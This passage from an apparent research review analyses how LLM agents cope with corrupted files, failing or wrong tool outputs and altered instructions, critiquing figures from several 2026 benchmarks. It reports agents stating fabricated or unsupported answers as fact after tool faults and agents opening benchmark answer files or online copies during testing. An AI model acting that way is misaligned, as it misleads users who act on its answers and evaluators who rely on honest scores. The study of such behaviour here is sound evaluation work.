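The difference could be large. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* lists an accuracy of 62.8% for GPT-5, a larger model than GPT-5-mini, so many of the clean answers in this study were probably wrong. Mazhar and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the clean runs.

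The cost figures must use another definition, because otherwise they contradict the table. A quarter of the detours with recovery, or about 10% of all runs, cost at least 2.49 times the normal amount. If these were among the 16.3% of expensive runs that were "correct", expensive runs would make up at least 62% of the total. Another quarter of the detours cost at most 1.08 times the normal amount. If these were among the 23.8% of cheap runs that were "correct", cheap runs would make up at least 42%, and the two groups would add up to at least 104%, which is impossible.

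The most likely explanation is that the cost figures count answers that match GAIA's answer key. If so, many of the runs that recovered repeated a wrong answer.

The paper also gives recovery rates for the five costliest corruptions, and they are far lower than the overall share:

| Corruption | Median cost | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 2.4 | 23.3% |
| Watermark | 2.1 | 7.0% |
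| Redacted passages | 1.9 | 17.8% |
| Low contrast | 1.8 | 9.3% |
| Misread letters | 1.4 | 21.7% |

The overall share (44.8% if the unaffected runs are included) covers all three models and about 20 corruptions, while the paper labels the five rates as results for GPT-5-mini alone. The overall share and the five rates can both be correct if the other corruptions were much milder. For example, if these five made up a quarter of GPT-5-mini's runs, the model would have had to recover in about 60% of its other runs to reach its overall figure.

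The label is doubtful, though. A rate of 7.0% requires at least 43 runs, of which 3 recovered, but the study has only 32 tasks, and only some include an image. The rates may cover all three models or several rounds of watermarking, and they may count correct answers, as the cost figures seem to. They are good evidence that some corruptions are expensive and rarely overcome, but subtracting them from the overall share would be meaningless.

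### How much of the effect is noise

The paper doesn't state how large a distance counts as a changed path. If any difference counts, up to half of the clean pairs would qualify, so an unknown number of the detours may have nothing to do with the corruption.

Noise can explain only a small share of the detours, because few runs were unaffected. Runs in which the corruption had no effect would behave like repeated clean runs, so at least half of them would keep their path. Those that also kept their answer would appear in the table as unaffected, and only 4.5% of all runs did. Noise can therefore account for detours in at most about another 4.5% of runs, out of the 40.3% that took detours.

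The same reasoning applies to silent corruption. Mazhar and colleagues give no noise floor for answers. If a repeated clean run gave a different answer a quarter of the time, whether or not its path changed, noise would account for about 1.5 of the 15.3 percentage points. Noise could account for more of the runs in which both path and answer changed, because a longer path gives the answer more chances to vary.

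The limit on detours depends on the noise floor being low. If nine in ten pairs of clean runs had taken different paths, noise could explain about 40% of runs, which is all of the detours. The researchers measured the floor on 20 tasks and don't name the model they used. They set the temperature to zero, but Rabanser and colleagues note that users can't adjust the temperature of reasoning models, so the setting may not have applied to GPT-5-mini. Repeated clean runs with each model would show whether its noise floor is low.

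### Damage that no agent can repair

Some corruptions, such as redaction, can remove the information needed to answer the question. Later agents can't recover it from the text they receive, as with the summary that left out the exact holiday deadline. The team could search the web, but that won't help with a figure that exists only in the attached file. If the team correctly reports that the passage is missing, the study counts this as a changed answer. If the team also stopped early, the run falls into what the paper calls the most severe category.

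A team may be able to repair shuffled paragraphs, because all the sentences are still there. Duplicate rows are harder to repair. A team can remove them if it realises they are copies, but two identical rows may also be two genuine sales of the same amount. The paper doesn't separate repairable from unrepairable damage, so the 39.9% of runs in which both path and answer changed include both failures to repair and cases where no repair was possible.

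The researchers used the same arrangement of agents throughout, so the clean and corrupted runs are comparable, but the study doesn't show whether another coordinator, or a single agent, would have noticed more of the faults. Mazhar and colleagues say that the exact rates depend on the setup, and they expect only the general pattern to hold elsewhere. The models are also dated. According to Steel.dev, the best systems on GAIA's official leaderboard had reached 92.4% by April 2026, mostly by combining several stronger models.

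## Tools that fail or return wrong results

A tool can fail at any point in a run, whereas a corrupted attachment is damaged from the start. The tool may return an error message or a wrong result that looks normal.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier €1,000 from a dollar account. It gets the exchange rate from one tool, multiplies it by 1,000, and gives the result to a payment tool. The correct rate is $1.10 per euro, so the payment should be $1,100. If the rate tool returns "service unavailable", the agent can't calculate the amount, so it has to try again, find the rate elsewhere, or report that it can't pay. If the tool returns an old rate of $1.01, the agent pays $1,010, the payment tool confirms the payment, and the log shows no error.

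The wrong rate is 8% too low, which makes the payment 8% too low. The sensitivity ratio is 1, so the error persists without growing. A threshold could make its effect larger. For example, if payments above $1,050 need a manager's approval, the wrong rate also causes the payment to skip approval.

In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with many tools, agents never used the error message from an explicit failure as an input to a later call. When a tool failed silently, though, they used the invalid value it returned as evidence for further calls.

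### How often agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, with single faults injected. Three kinds of fault produced an error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an error message and 58.8% of cases with a wrong value.

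They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded. If they reported such unrelated problems equally often when the value was wrong, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

Unnoticed errors did not always change what the agents did. Two clean runs of the same task left the files, bookings and other records in the same state 63.3% of the time. A run with a wrong value matched a clean run 60.4% of the time, a difference within the noise. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But this measure does not cover what the agent tells the user, so a wrong value in the reply would not count.

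In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the agents' answers in 2,100 runs with faults. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended with a false or unsupported answer stated as fact. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% did, and 78.1% ended without any such claim, usually by reporting that the data was unavailable. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a file, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Error messages can therefore leave more tasks unfinished than wrong values do, but wrong values more often lead to answers that someone will act on.

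### Faults in a graph of dependent calls

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested nine models on 400 tasks. Each task starts as a graph of tool calls, in which an arrow leads from one call to any call that needs its output. A language model assembles the graph from 270 simulated tools and then writes a user request that requires those calls. Because the graph comes first, the researchers know every valid route through the task. They built 100 tasks at each of four levels:

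| Level | Structure | Average calls | Valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A single line of calls | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One step has a substitute, such as a second rate service | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One step can use either of two multi-call sequences | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | A longer graph with at least two such choices | 11.0 | 6 |

There are four kinds of fault, since a tool can return either an error message or a wrong result, on either the first call only or every call. An agent can overcome a first-call fault by retrying. If the fault affects every call, the agent has to complete the task another way or, at C1, where there is no other way, stop and report the problem.

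The researchers chose the failing tool in advance from the shortest valid route. If that tool has substitutes, the fault affects only the one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. At C4, each set of substitutes can have its own fault, so one run may contain several faults.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed. Where there are two numbers, the second comes from runs whose prompt warned that tools might fail, described what a usable result looks like, and told the agent to stop if a step was impossible.

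| Model | No fault | Passing error | Lasting error | Passing wrong result | Lasting wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 → 66 | 33 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 9 → 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |

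Without the warning, wrong results badly hurt performance even when a single retry would have returned the correct one. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from a fault, meaning that they responded to it correctly, whether or not they finished the task. DeepSeek recovered from 85% of passing errors, 38% of lasting errors and 12% of each kind of wrong result. Claude recovered from 60% of passing errors, 28% of lasting errors, and 5% and 7% of the two kinds of wrong result.

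The warning brought Claude's success with temporary errors back to its normal level, so the model had been able to retry but often hadn't. Kraishan also tried instructing agents to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this made no difference. That test covered only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and its wrong values were subtler than those Zhu and colleagues used, which were easy to spot, such as a price of −$50 or Tokyo's weather in response to a question about Beijing. An old exchange rate would be harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues also didn't use the warning in runs without faults, so it may cause false alarms that they did not measure.

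Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on clean tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. Six models are weak evidence for a trend. The Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 397 billion parameters had almost the same success on clean tasks (41.5% and 42.0%), so differences between developers may matter more than size.

### Whether longer chains make a fault worse

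Zhu and colleagues report that success and recovery decline from C2 to C4, but longer tasks are also harder when every tool works. Dividing the success rate with a fault by the success rate without it gives the system's retention, which helps separate the effect of the fault from the difficulty of the task. The next table shows retention for seven of the nine models combined (all but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using the prompt without a warning. It omits lasting faults at C1 because success there means stopping.

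| Level | Success without a fault | Retention: passing error | Lasting error | Passing wrong result | Lasting wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 73% | 73% | – | 3% | – |
| C2 | 59% | 90% | 85% | 26% | 23% |
| C3 | 59% | 92% | 39% | 10% | 7% |
| C4 | 41% | 82% | 46% | 12% | 14% |

The most useful comparison is between C3 and C4. The number of calls rises from 6.7 to 11, and success without a fault falls by almost a third, as it would if each extra call simply added another chance of failure. Retention falls for passing errors, though this could be chance, and rises slightly for the other three kinds of fault. If a fault did more harm in runs with more calls, retention should have fallen clearly, especially since C4 runs can contain several faults.

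Retention for lasting errors probably drops from C2 to C3 because an agent at C2 can often replace the failed tool with a single other tool, while at C3 it has to switch to a different sequence of calls. Length is a less likely explanation, since the chains are only about one call longer at C3. The worst result for temporary errors is at C1, the shortest level, mainly because Claude, GLM and MiniMax often gave up there instead of retrying.

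This test gives no sign that longer chains make a fault more likely to ruin a task, though the levels differ in structure as well as length, which limits the comparison. It also can't show whether the resulting errors get bigger, because a task counts as failed whether one figure is wrong or ten.

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk compounds. With faulty tools, the twelve models tested solved an average of 42% of tasks with up to three tools, 39% with four and 34% with five or more. The paper doesn't report success rates without faults for each number of tools, so the decline could reflect that longer tasks are harder. Comparing task types is more informative. The models solved an average of 42% of tasks whose calls could run independently and 37% of tasks in which each call needed the output of an earlier one. Errors spreading through dependent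 calls would produce such a gap, but the two groups contain different tasks, which could also explain it.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of chain length directly by putting one error into the first stage of arithmetic chains with three to seven stages. When a tool reported a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the calculation itself and no later stage was wrong. Hidden faults, such as a corrupted earlier result, made an average of 0.9 later stages wrong in the shortest chains and 4.7 in the longest. Each stage calculates with the previous answer, so even an error that only persists makes more stages wrong in a longer chain, and the increase alone does not show that the error grew.

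### Faulty tools compared with unclear users

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, compared tool noise and user noise on the same tasks. Their tool noise includes failed calls and incomplete or wrong results, and user noise includes vague, contradictory and irrelevant instructions. The averages here cover all 25 model settings in their results.

| Tasks | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
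|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, average | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% |
| VitaBench, average | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| VitaBench, GPT-5.2 | 53% | 45% | 45% |

On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, tool noise did much more damage than user noise. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a confused user meant, but can't guess a fact that only the tool can supply. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise did about equal damage, so the explanation doesn't hold everywhere. There is also no common scale for measuring the amount of each kind. The noise is worse than everyday noise, because the researchers tuned its generator to lower a strong model's scores as far as possible while keeping the tasks solvable.

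Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise occurred. For most models, noise in the middle of a run did more harm than noise at the start or the end. So errors don't seem to simply grow with every step, since early noise would then have the most steps to grow and do the most harm. They suggest that agents are more cautious early on. An early fault also leaves more time for repair.

### Rewording and faults together

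A system in everyday use may face unusual wording and faulty tools in the same run. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested this combination on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, using 20 short tasks such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. In the runs with faults, about 17.5% of tool calls failed by design.

Gemini's success fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest rewording, and the paper gives 84.0% for rewording and faults combined. The third figure can't be compared directly with the first two. Those correspond to 155 and 141 of 160 runs, a total reached only by counting runs with and without faults together. The third is supposed to be the share of tasks solved in both of two attempts, a stricter measure. There were 40 such pairs, and no whole number out of 40 gives 84.0%.

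The separate effect of faults is just as unclear. Gupta attributes drops of 7.5 and 10.0 points to faults in the two agent designs, but another table gives the same drops for rewording. In an additional test with one type of fault at a time, agents succeeded in 98.8% of runs with timeouts and 93.8% of runs with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests). The experiment is therefore fair evidence that rewording reduced performance by about nine points, but it does not reliably show whether faults make the effect of rewording worse.

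### When retrying helps

Retrying damps a fault if the next call is likely to succeed. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, temporary failures had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, so three retries would clear 87.5% of them. If the tool is permanently unavailable, retries only waste time. They can also do damage when a call has effects outside the agent. For example, if a payment went through but the confirmation timed out, a retry pays the supplier twice.

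The agent has to work out what kind of failure it faces. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separated tasks that require a retry, a substitute tool or stopping, and found that tool failures lowered performance in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set. In Tian and colleagues' tests, agents most often responded to a first failure by calling the same tool again, but models that did this more often were not clearly more successful. After an agent had failed a task, telling it what was wrong with the tools raised overall accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 11.5 points for giving it ten more rounds without this information.

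Agents rarely retry a call that returns a wrong result. In 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues' agents repeated the call at most once. A retry may not help anyway. If the rate service still has the old exchange rate of $1.01 in memory, a second call returns $1.01 again. The match looks like confirmation, but both results come from the same source. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic chains, retrying with a hidden fault still present reproduced the error and delayed its discovery.

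Reflection can make the effect of a temporary fault permanent. In the Reflexion design, an agent that fails writes itself a lesson and tries again with that lesson in its context. Suppose the supplier complains that the $1,010 was too little, and the agent concludes that the bank deducts a fee and that it should add 9% to every payment. After the rate service recovers, the agent still applies the lesson and pays $1,199 for the next €1,000 invoice.

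Gupta compared Reflexion with ReAct, a simpler loop of reasoning and acting. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), using 1.2 extra tool calls per fault, and Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%), using 1.8. If the two designs were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight. The count also seems to include only explicit errors such as timeouts, so it can't show whether agents draw bad lessons from false data. Gupta suggested that ReAct's simpler retry logic explains the difference, but did not examine the lessons the Reflexion agents wrote.

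Checks outside the agent have better evidence. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compares figures in the final answer with the tool outputs and repeats simple calculations, and a second model that watches the run after an error. Together they raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. The comparison with tool outputs would miss the wrong exchange rate, though, because the tool did return $1.01.

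*Outcome Monitors* (2026) instead attaches a note to a suspicious result, naming the problem and the tools that could help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that these notes raised success on Zhu and colleagues' tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a stricter design that withholds the suspicious value. Only 1.7% of answers were then wrong, but the system achieves this by declining to answer. Retrying alone worked better for faults that cleared within one or two calls.

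## Altered instructions and context, and whether stronger models resist them better

An agent can also go wrong because of the material it starts with, such as an outdated procedure or notes that leave out a figure. *AgentPerturb*, published by researchers from Tencent and three universities in October 2026, compares how such changes affect ten recent models. All ten did worse, by very different amounts, and the stronger models did not reliably have smaller drops in performance.

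### Twelve kinds of altered input

The study alters one of four inputs: the user's request, the procedure for the task, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. Each edit removes something the agent needs, adds something irrelevant, or makes something incorrect. That gives twelve kinds of perturbation, which this table applies to the invented agent that pays a supplier €1,000 from a dollar account:

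| Input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No amount | A long aside about last year's invoices | Misspelt supplier name |
| Procedure | No approval step | An old procedure beside the current one | Approval after payment |
| Context | No agreed payment date | Notes about another supplier | Invoice assigned to the wrong department |
| Tool description | A required field left out | A payment tool that doesn't exist | Rate in "euros per dollar" when the tool returns dollars per euro |

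A language model wrote the edits. Another model checked that only one input had changed, that the right answer was the same, and that the agent could still reach it. When an edit removed information, sometimes the agent could recover it only by asking a simulated user.

The losses are probably larger than everyday mistakes would cause, because the edits were meant to be ones that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice. Irrelevant additions to a request or procedure also had to be at least 300 words long. Some of the incorrect edits were much milder, such as a typing error, so the three kinds of change aren't equally strong.

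The tasks come from two benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across ordinary software applications, graded pass or fail. Each model attempted every task once unchanged and once with each of the twelve perturbations. All runs used the same agent software, Codex CLI. The capability score in the next table is an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and the losses are percentages of each model's score on the unchanged tasks.

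| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents, clean | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
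| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. Averaging the ten models' individual relative losses instead gives 21.6% and 29.9%. The second Toolathlon figure is higher because models with low clean scores tended to lose a larger share of their score.

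The figures for single models are imprecise because each clean score comes from one attempt at 25 tasks. GLM-5.2 solved four Toolathlon tasks without an edit. If it had solved three, its loss would be 41% instead of 55.6%, and if it had solved two, 11%. Kimi-K3's 2.5% loss on APEX-Agents is also imprecise. Two attempts by GPT-5.5 at the same GAIA task disagreed about a quarter of the time, and with that much variation, an average over 25 tasks is typically off by about seven points. If Kimi-K3's clean score were 47 instead of 40, its loss would be 17%. The overall direction is much more certain, since noise alone in the clean runs would have made some models appear to improve, and none did on either benchmark.

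### Different weak points on the two benchmarks

Only five models had scores for each kind of perturbation on both benchmarks: the two DeepSeek models, the two Kimi models and Qwen3.8-Max. On APEX-Agents, altered procedures did the most harm of the four inputs, and irrelevant additions did the most harm of the three changes. Among combinations of input and change, incorrect procedures did the most harm, but only slightly more than several others. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other combination.

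The Toolathlon result probably depends partly on whether agents ask the user for missing information. If a request leaves out the amount to pay and no file contains it, the agent has to ask. A model that usually finishes tasks without help may guess instead.

The APEX-Agents tasks come without any earlier conversation, so for the context tests the language model generated one and then altered it. The clean runs seem to have used the original tasks. If so, the measured loss includes the effect of adding a conversation as well as the effect of altering it.

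*AgentPerturb* concludes that which input is altered matters more than how it is altered. The researchers tested this by checking whether pairs of perturbations hurt the same models on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.45 for pairs that altered the same input, 0.37 for pairs that shared only the kind of change, and 0.39 for pairs that shared neither. The conclusion therefore rests on differences of 0.08 and 0.06, and both confidence intervals start at 0.00 after rounding.

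### Why a false tool description does more harm than a missing tool

For Hunyuan-3-High, the study compared 67 edits to the tool descriptions:

| Edit | Number | Drop in success | Change in average tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a description | 19 | 21.1 points | +97,616 |
| Remove one of a tool's listed actions | 6 | 16.7 points | −2,452 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points | −19,691 |
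| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 points | +11,652 |

A false description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. An agent that calls a non-existent tool gets an error and can choose another, and an agent that lacks a tool can look for another way to do the task. A tool with a false description still works, so no error appears. In one case, a tool for reading text files was falsely described as able to open only certain file types. An agent that believes this has no reason to try other types, so it never finds out that the description is wrong.

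The error can also enter a calculation, as in the supplier payment. If the description wrongly says the rate of 1.10 is in euros per dollar, the agent divides €1,000 by 1.10 and pays $909 instead of $1,100. The number itself is correct, so checking it against another source would not reveal the mistake.

The factor of four comes from very few tasks. A drop of 21.1 points in 19 tasks is a net loss of four tasks, while the drops for adding and removing a tool are each a net loss of one. The groups also contained different tasks. The explanation has better support than the number, because agents in the tool-failure experiments likewise coped better with error messages than with wrong results that looked normal.

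### How a missing figure became a confident wrong answer

One APEX-Agents task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings before interest, taxes and some accounting charges. The buyer pays 4.5 times earnings, measured the same way, for a company that earns $466 million. If the market also values the acquired earnings at 17.1 times, the added value is (17.1 − 4.5) × $466 million = $5,871.6 million.

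The notes from the earlier conversation contained a plan for this calculation, and the edit deleted the 17.1 from it. That number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read, but the agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, which its procedure mentioned. The request also included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant. This suggested that the calculation needed a multiple, but the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097.0 million.

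That is the price of the acquired company, so the agent did the arithmetic correctly but answered a different question. It did not go back to the deck or ask the user, although asking would have earned credit in the grading. The same agent solved the task in the clean run.

In a second case, about whether a company had to make an extra regulatory filing, the agent relied on the wrong documents. The altered notes pointed to an internal policy instead of earlier filings. The agent correctly worked out that the rule covered only completed periods, but then followed a draft legal memo, without ever opening the final version, and gave the opposite answer.

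### Agents that never question their inputs

To see how common this was, the researchers read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after an edit but had solved the unchanged task. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it stated a problem clearly but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never suspected that its instructions, context or tools had been altered. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

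These runs can't show how often agents detect a problem, because they are all failures and exclude any run in which the agent detected the problem and recovered. Models can also detect a possible problem without mentioning it in their output.

Toolathlon supplied 20 of the 30 failures. The model solved 7 of its 25 unchanged tasks, and these 7 tasks had 84 perturbed runs. If 20 of those runs failed, 64 succeeded, which is about the 21.4% success rate that the study reports across all 300 perturbed runs. So almost no perturbed run solved a task that the clean run had failed. Random variation would normally produce some such runs, which makes it a less likely explanation for the 20 failures.

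The other ten failures, from APEX-Agents, don't match the drop in score as well. The score there fell from 88 to 47 over 300 runs, a loss equal to about 123 complete successes, and ten failures can explain at most ten of those. The rest must be lost partial credit or failures that the audit left out, although the paper says the audit covers every case.

### A few very expensive runs

Some agents reached the right answer but used many more tokens to do so. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average after an edit, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median token count for successful runs hardly changed, so a small number of very long runs must account for the higher average.

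Run lengths show the same pattern. With incorrect information, the median number of input tokens was 0.92 times its clean level, but the mean ratio was close to 2. Two extreme runs in the group of 93 could cause this gap. If 91 runs had a ratio of 0.92 and two had a ratio of 42, the mean would be 1.8.

Wrong information about tools can start such a run. In one APEX-Agents task, the altered notes listed the wrong document tool and a directory that didn't exist. They also included advice to check the tools' real descriptions, but the agent guessed at formats until a call worked at step 6. In the clean run, the agent made that call at step 2.

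### Princeton's tests of faults and changed formats

Besides the rewordings described earlier, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench with two other perturbations. In one, tool calls failed at random. In the other, tools returned the same information in a new format, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". The table shows the average share of clean accuracy that the agents kept. The figures come from Princeton University's published GAIA scores and its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks.

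| Perturbation | GAIA | Range on GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | 97% | 62–100% | 97% |
| Changed formats | 98% | 91–100% | 92% |
| Rewordings | 82% | 66–100% | 90% |

The high scores for changed formats are consistent with the damage from false tool descriptions. A renamed field still means the same thing, and the study's software translated renamed inputs back before running the tool, so an agent that followed the new description got the right result. In *AgentPerturb*, the descriptions were false, so following them led agents into error.

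The researchers conclude from the scores for failed calls that models handle technical failures gracefully but are vulnerable to wording. The failure test seems too gentle to support that conclusion. It put a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool retries up to three times before the agent sees a fault. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, and only about 2% of all calls would return a fault to the agent. Nine in ten of the faults were explicit errors such as timeouts, and none was a plausible wrong figure. Even so, one agent kept only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA. The tracker's averages show that this was GPT-5.2, which lost no accuracy to failed calls on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2*.

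The final version of the study also fixed several flaws in the GAIA tests. Agents had been able to open a file containing the answers, and some had gone directly to copies of the benchmark online. Such leaks can make agents appear more robust than they are, because an agent that looks up the answer will give it however the question is worded.

Another correction changed the consistency score for repeated runs. The old formula gave a task 0 unless all five attempts had the same outcome. The new one is (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of successful attempts, so four successes out of five now score 0.36. By late November 2026, the tracker still had no model released after May. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that the team has stopped adding new models to its main leaderboard to focus on reliability.

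### The same actions in a different order

From repeated runs, Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose the same kinds of action each time but vary their order. They use two scores to measure how similar two runs are. One compares the share of each kind of action, such as searches or page reads. The other is based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. If one run searches, reads, searches and calculates, while another searches twice, then reads and calculates, the first score is 1 because the shares are identical. The second score is 0.5 because matching the sequences takes two edits and each sequence has four actions.

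On GAIA, the 15 agents averaged 0.83 for the mix of actions and 0.67 for their order, and all scored higher for the mix. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 for the mix and 0.75 for the order. The study interprets the gap as a sign that planning is less stable than the choice of actions.

Part of the gap comes from the measures, because a small difference between runs barely changes the mix score but counts in full toward the order score. Suppose one run consists of five searches and five page reads, and a second run is the same except that a read replaces one search. The order score is 0.90 and the mix score is 0.99, even though the runs differ in which action was chosen, not in the order of the actions they share. The pattern may well be real, but the two averages alone don't establish it.

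### Whether capability damps a perturbation

A more capable model should be better at spotting a missing step or working out what a garbled instruction meant. This must be true at the extreme, because a model that solved every task under every perturbation would lose no accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current models are too far from perfect accuracy for it to matter.

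In *AgentPerturb*, the three most capable models lost an average of 8% on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, while the other seven lost 27% and 35%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between capability and robustness, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.37 on Toolathlon. Neither correlation reaches the roughly 0.65 needed for statistical significance with so few models.

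There are also large exceptions. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart in capability, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. GLM-5.2 lost less than its predecessor on APEX-Agents but more than twice as much on Toolathlon.

Models' robustness on one benchmark was almost uncorrelated with their robustness on the other (rank correlation of about 0.05). Robustness may depend on the type of task, or the measurements may have been too noisy to show a stable ranking because they relied on single clean runs. Such noise would also hide part of any real effect of capability. Repeating the clean runs would help distinguish these explanations.

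Princeton's data also suggest that stronger agents resist rewording better, but they are just as inconclusive. Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the share of it kept after rewording is about 0.45, slightly below the 0.52 needed for significance. A high share can also mislead when an agent is weak to begin with. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* reports that this model, the weakest agent, had an accuracy of only 20.5% on τ-bench but kept all of it under both rewordings and failed calls. It may have solved only tasks so easy that the changes made no difference. On GAIA, it kept 66% of its accuracy after rewording, the lowest share of any agent.

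At best, damping is therefore a moderate average effect that doesn't predict how a particular model will do on a particular kind of task. The only audit of failures covers DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so there is no evidence on whether GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 lost less because they questioned altered inputs or because they relied on them less.

Stronger models don't necessarily act more consistently between runs either. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task. Of the 15 agents, GPT-5.5 varied the most on GAIA in both the mix and the order of its actions, although rewording reduced its accuracy only slightly. Its overall consistency score was 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, where there are fewer ways to reach a valid result, according to Princeton University.

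## A wrong figure passed along a report-writing pipeline

Most of the experiments with faults compare final answers, so they show whether a mistake mattered but not what happened to it along the way. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Singh and Pawar followed 346 wrong figures through four agents that write a financial report. More than a third disappeared without any check. Checks between the agents removed most of the others, while a check on the finished report removed very few.

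### From a cost figure to an approved conclusion

The agents answer 140 questions from FinanceBench, a test based on companies' published accounts. A researcher collects the facts, an analyst uses them in calculations, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer edits and approves the text. Before the analyst starts, a program alters two or three figures in the researcher's notes. It changes dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The reviewer doesn't see the accounts, so it can notice that two figures disagree but can't tell if both are wrong.

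In one example, the analyst receives a figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's 2022 costs, which is 12.8% higher than the correct figure of about $63.1 billion. The analyst uses it to calculate growth from 2021, when costs were about $59.3 billion, and gets 20% instead of about 6.5%. The writer then describes this growth in prose, and the reviewer approves the description as a conclusion.

In this case the error does grow. Measured as the difference divided by the larger value, the two cost figures are 0.11 apart and the two growth rates are 0.68 apart, so the analyst's stage has a sensitivity ratio of about 6. The amplification comes from the arithmetic rather than the language model, because a growth rate depends on the small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in one of them can change it a lot. If the analyst had calculated costs per employee instead, the result would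 have been 12.8% too high, like the original figure.

Singh and Pawar are more concerned with how the error changes form. Anyone with the accounts can check the $71.2 billion figure and see that it is wrong. To check the growth rate, they have to repeat the calculation, and a sentence about sharply rising costs may contain no number to check.

### Fewer errors, but harder to see

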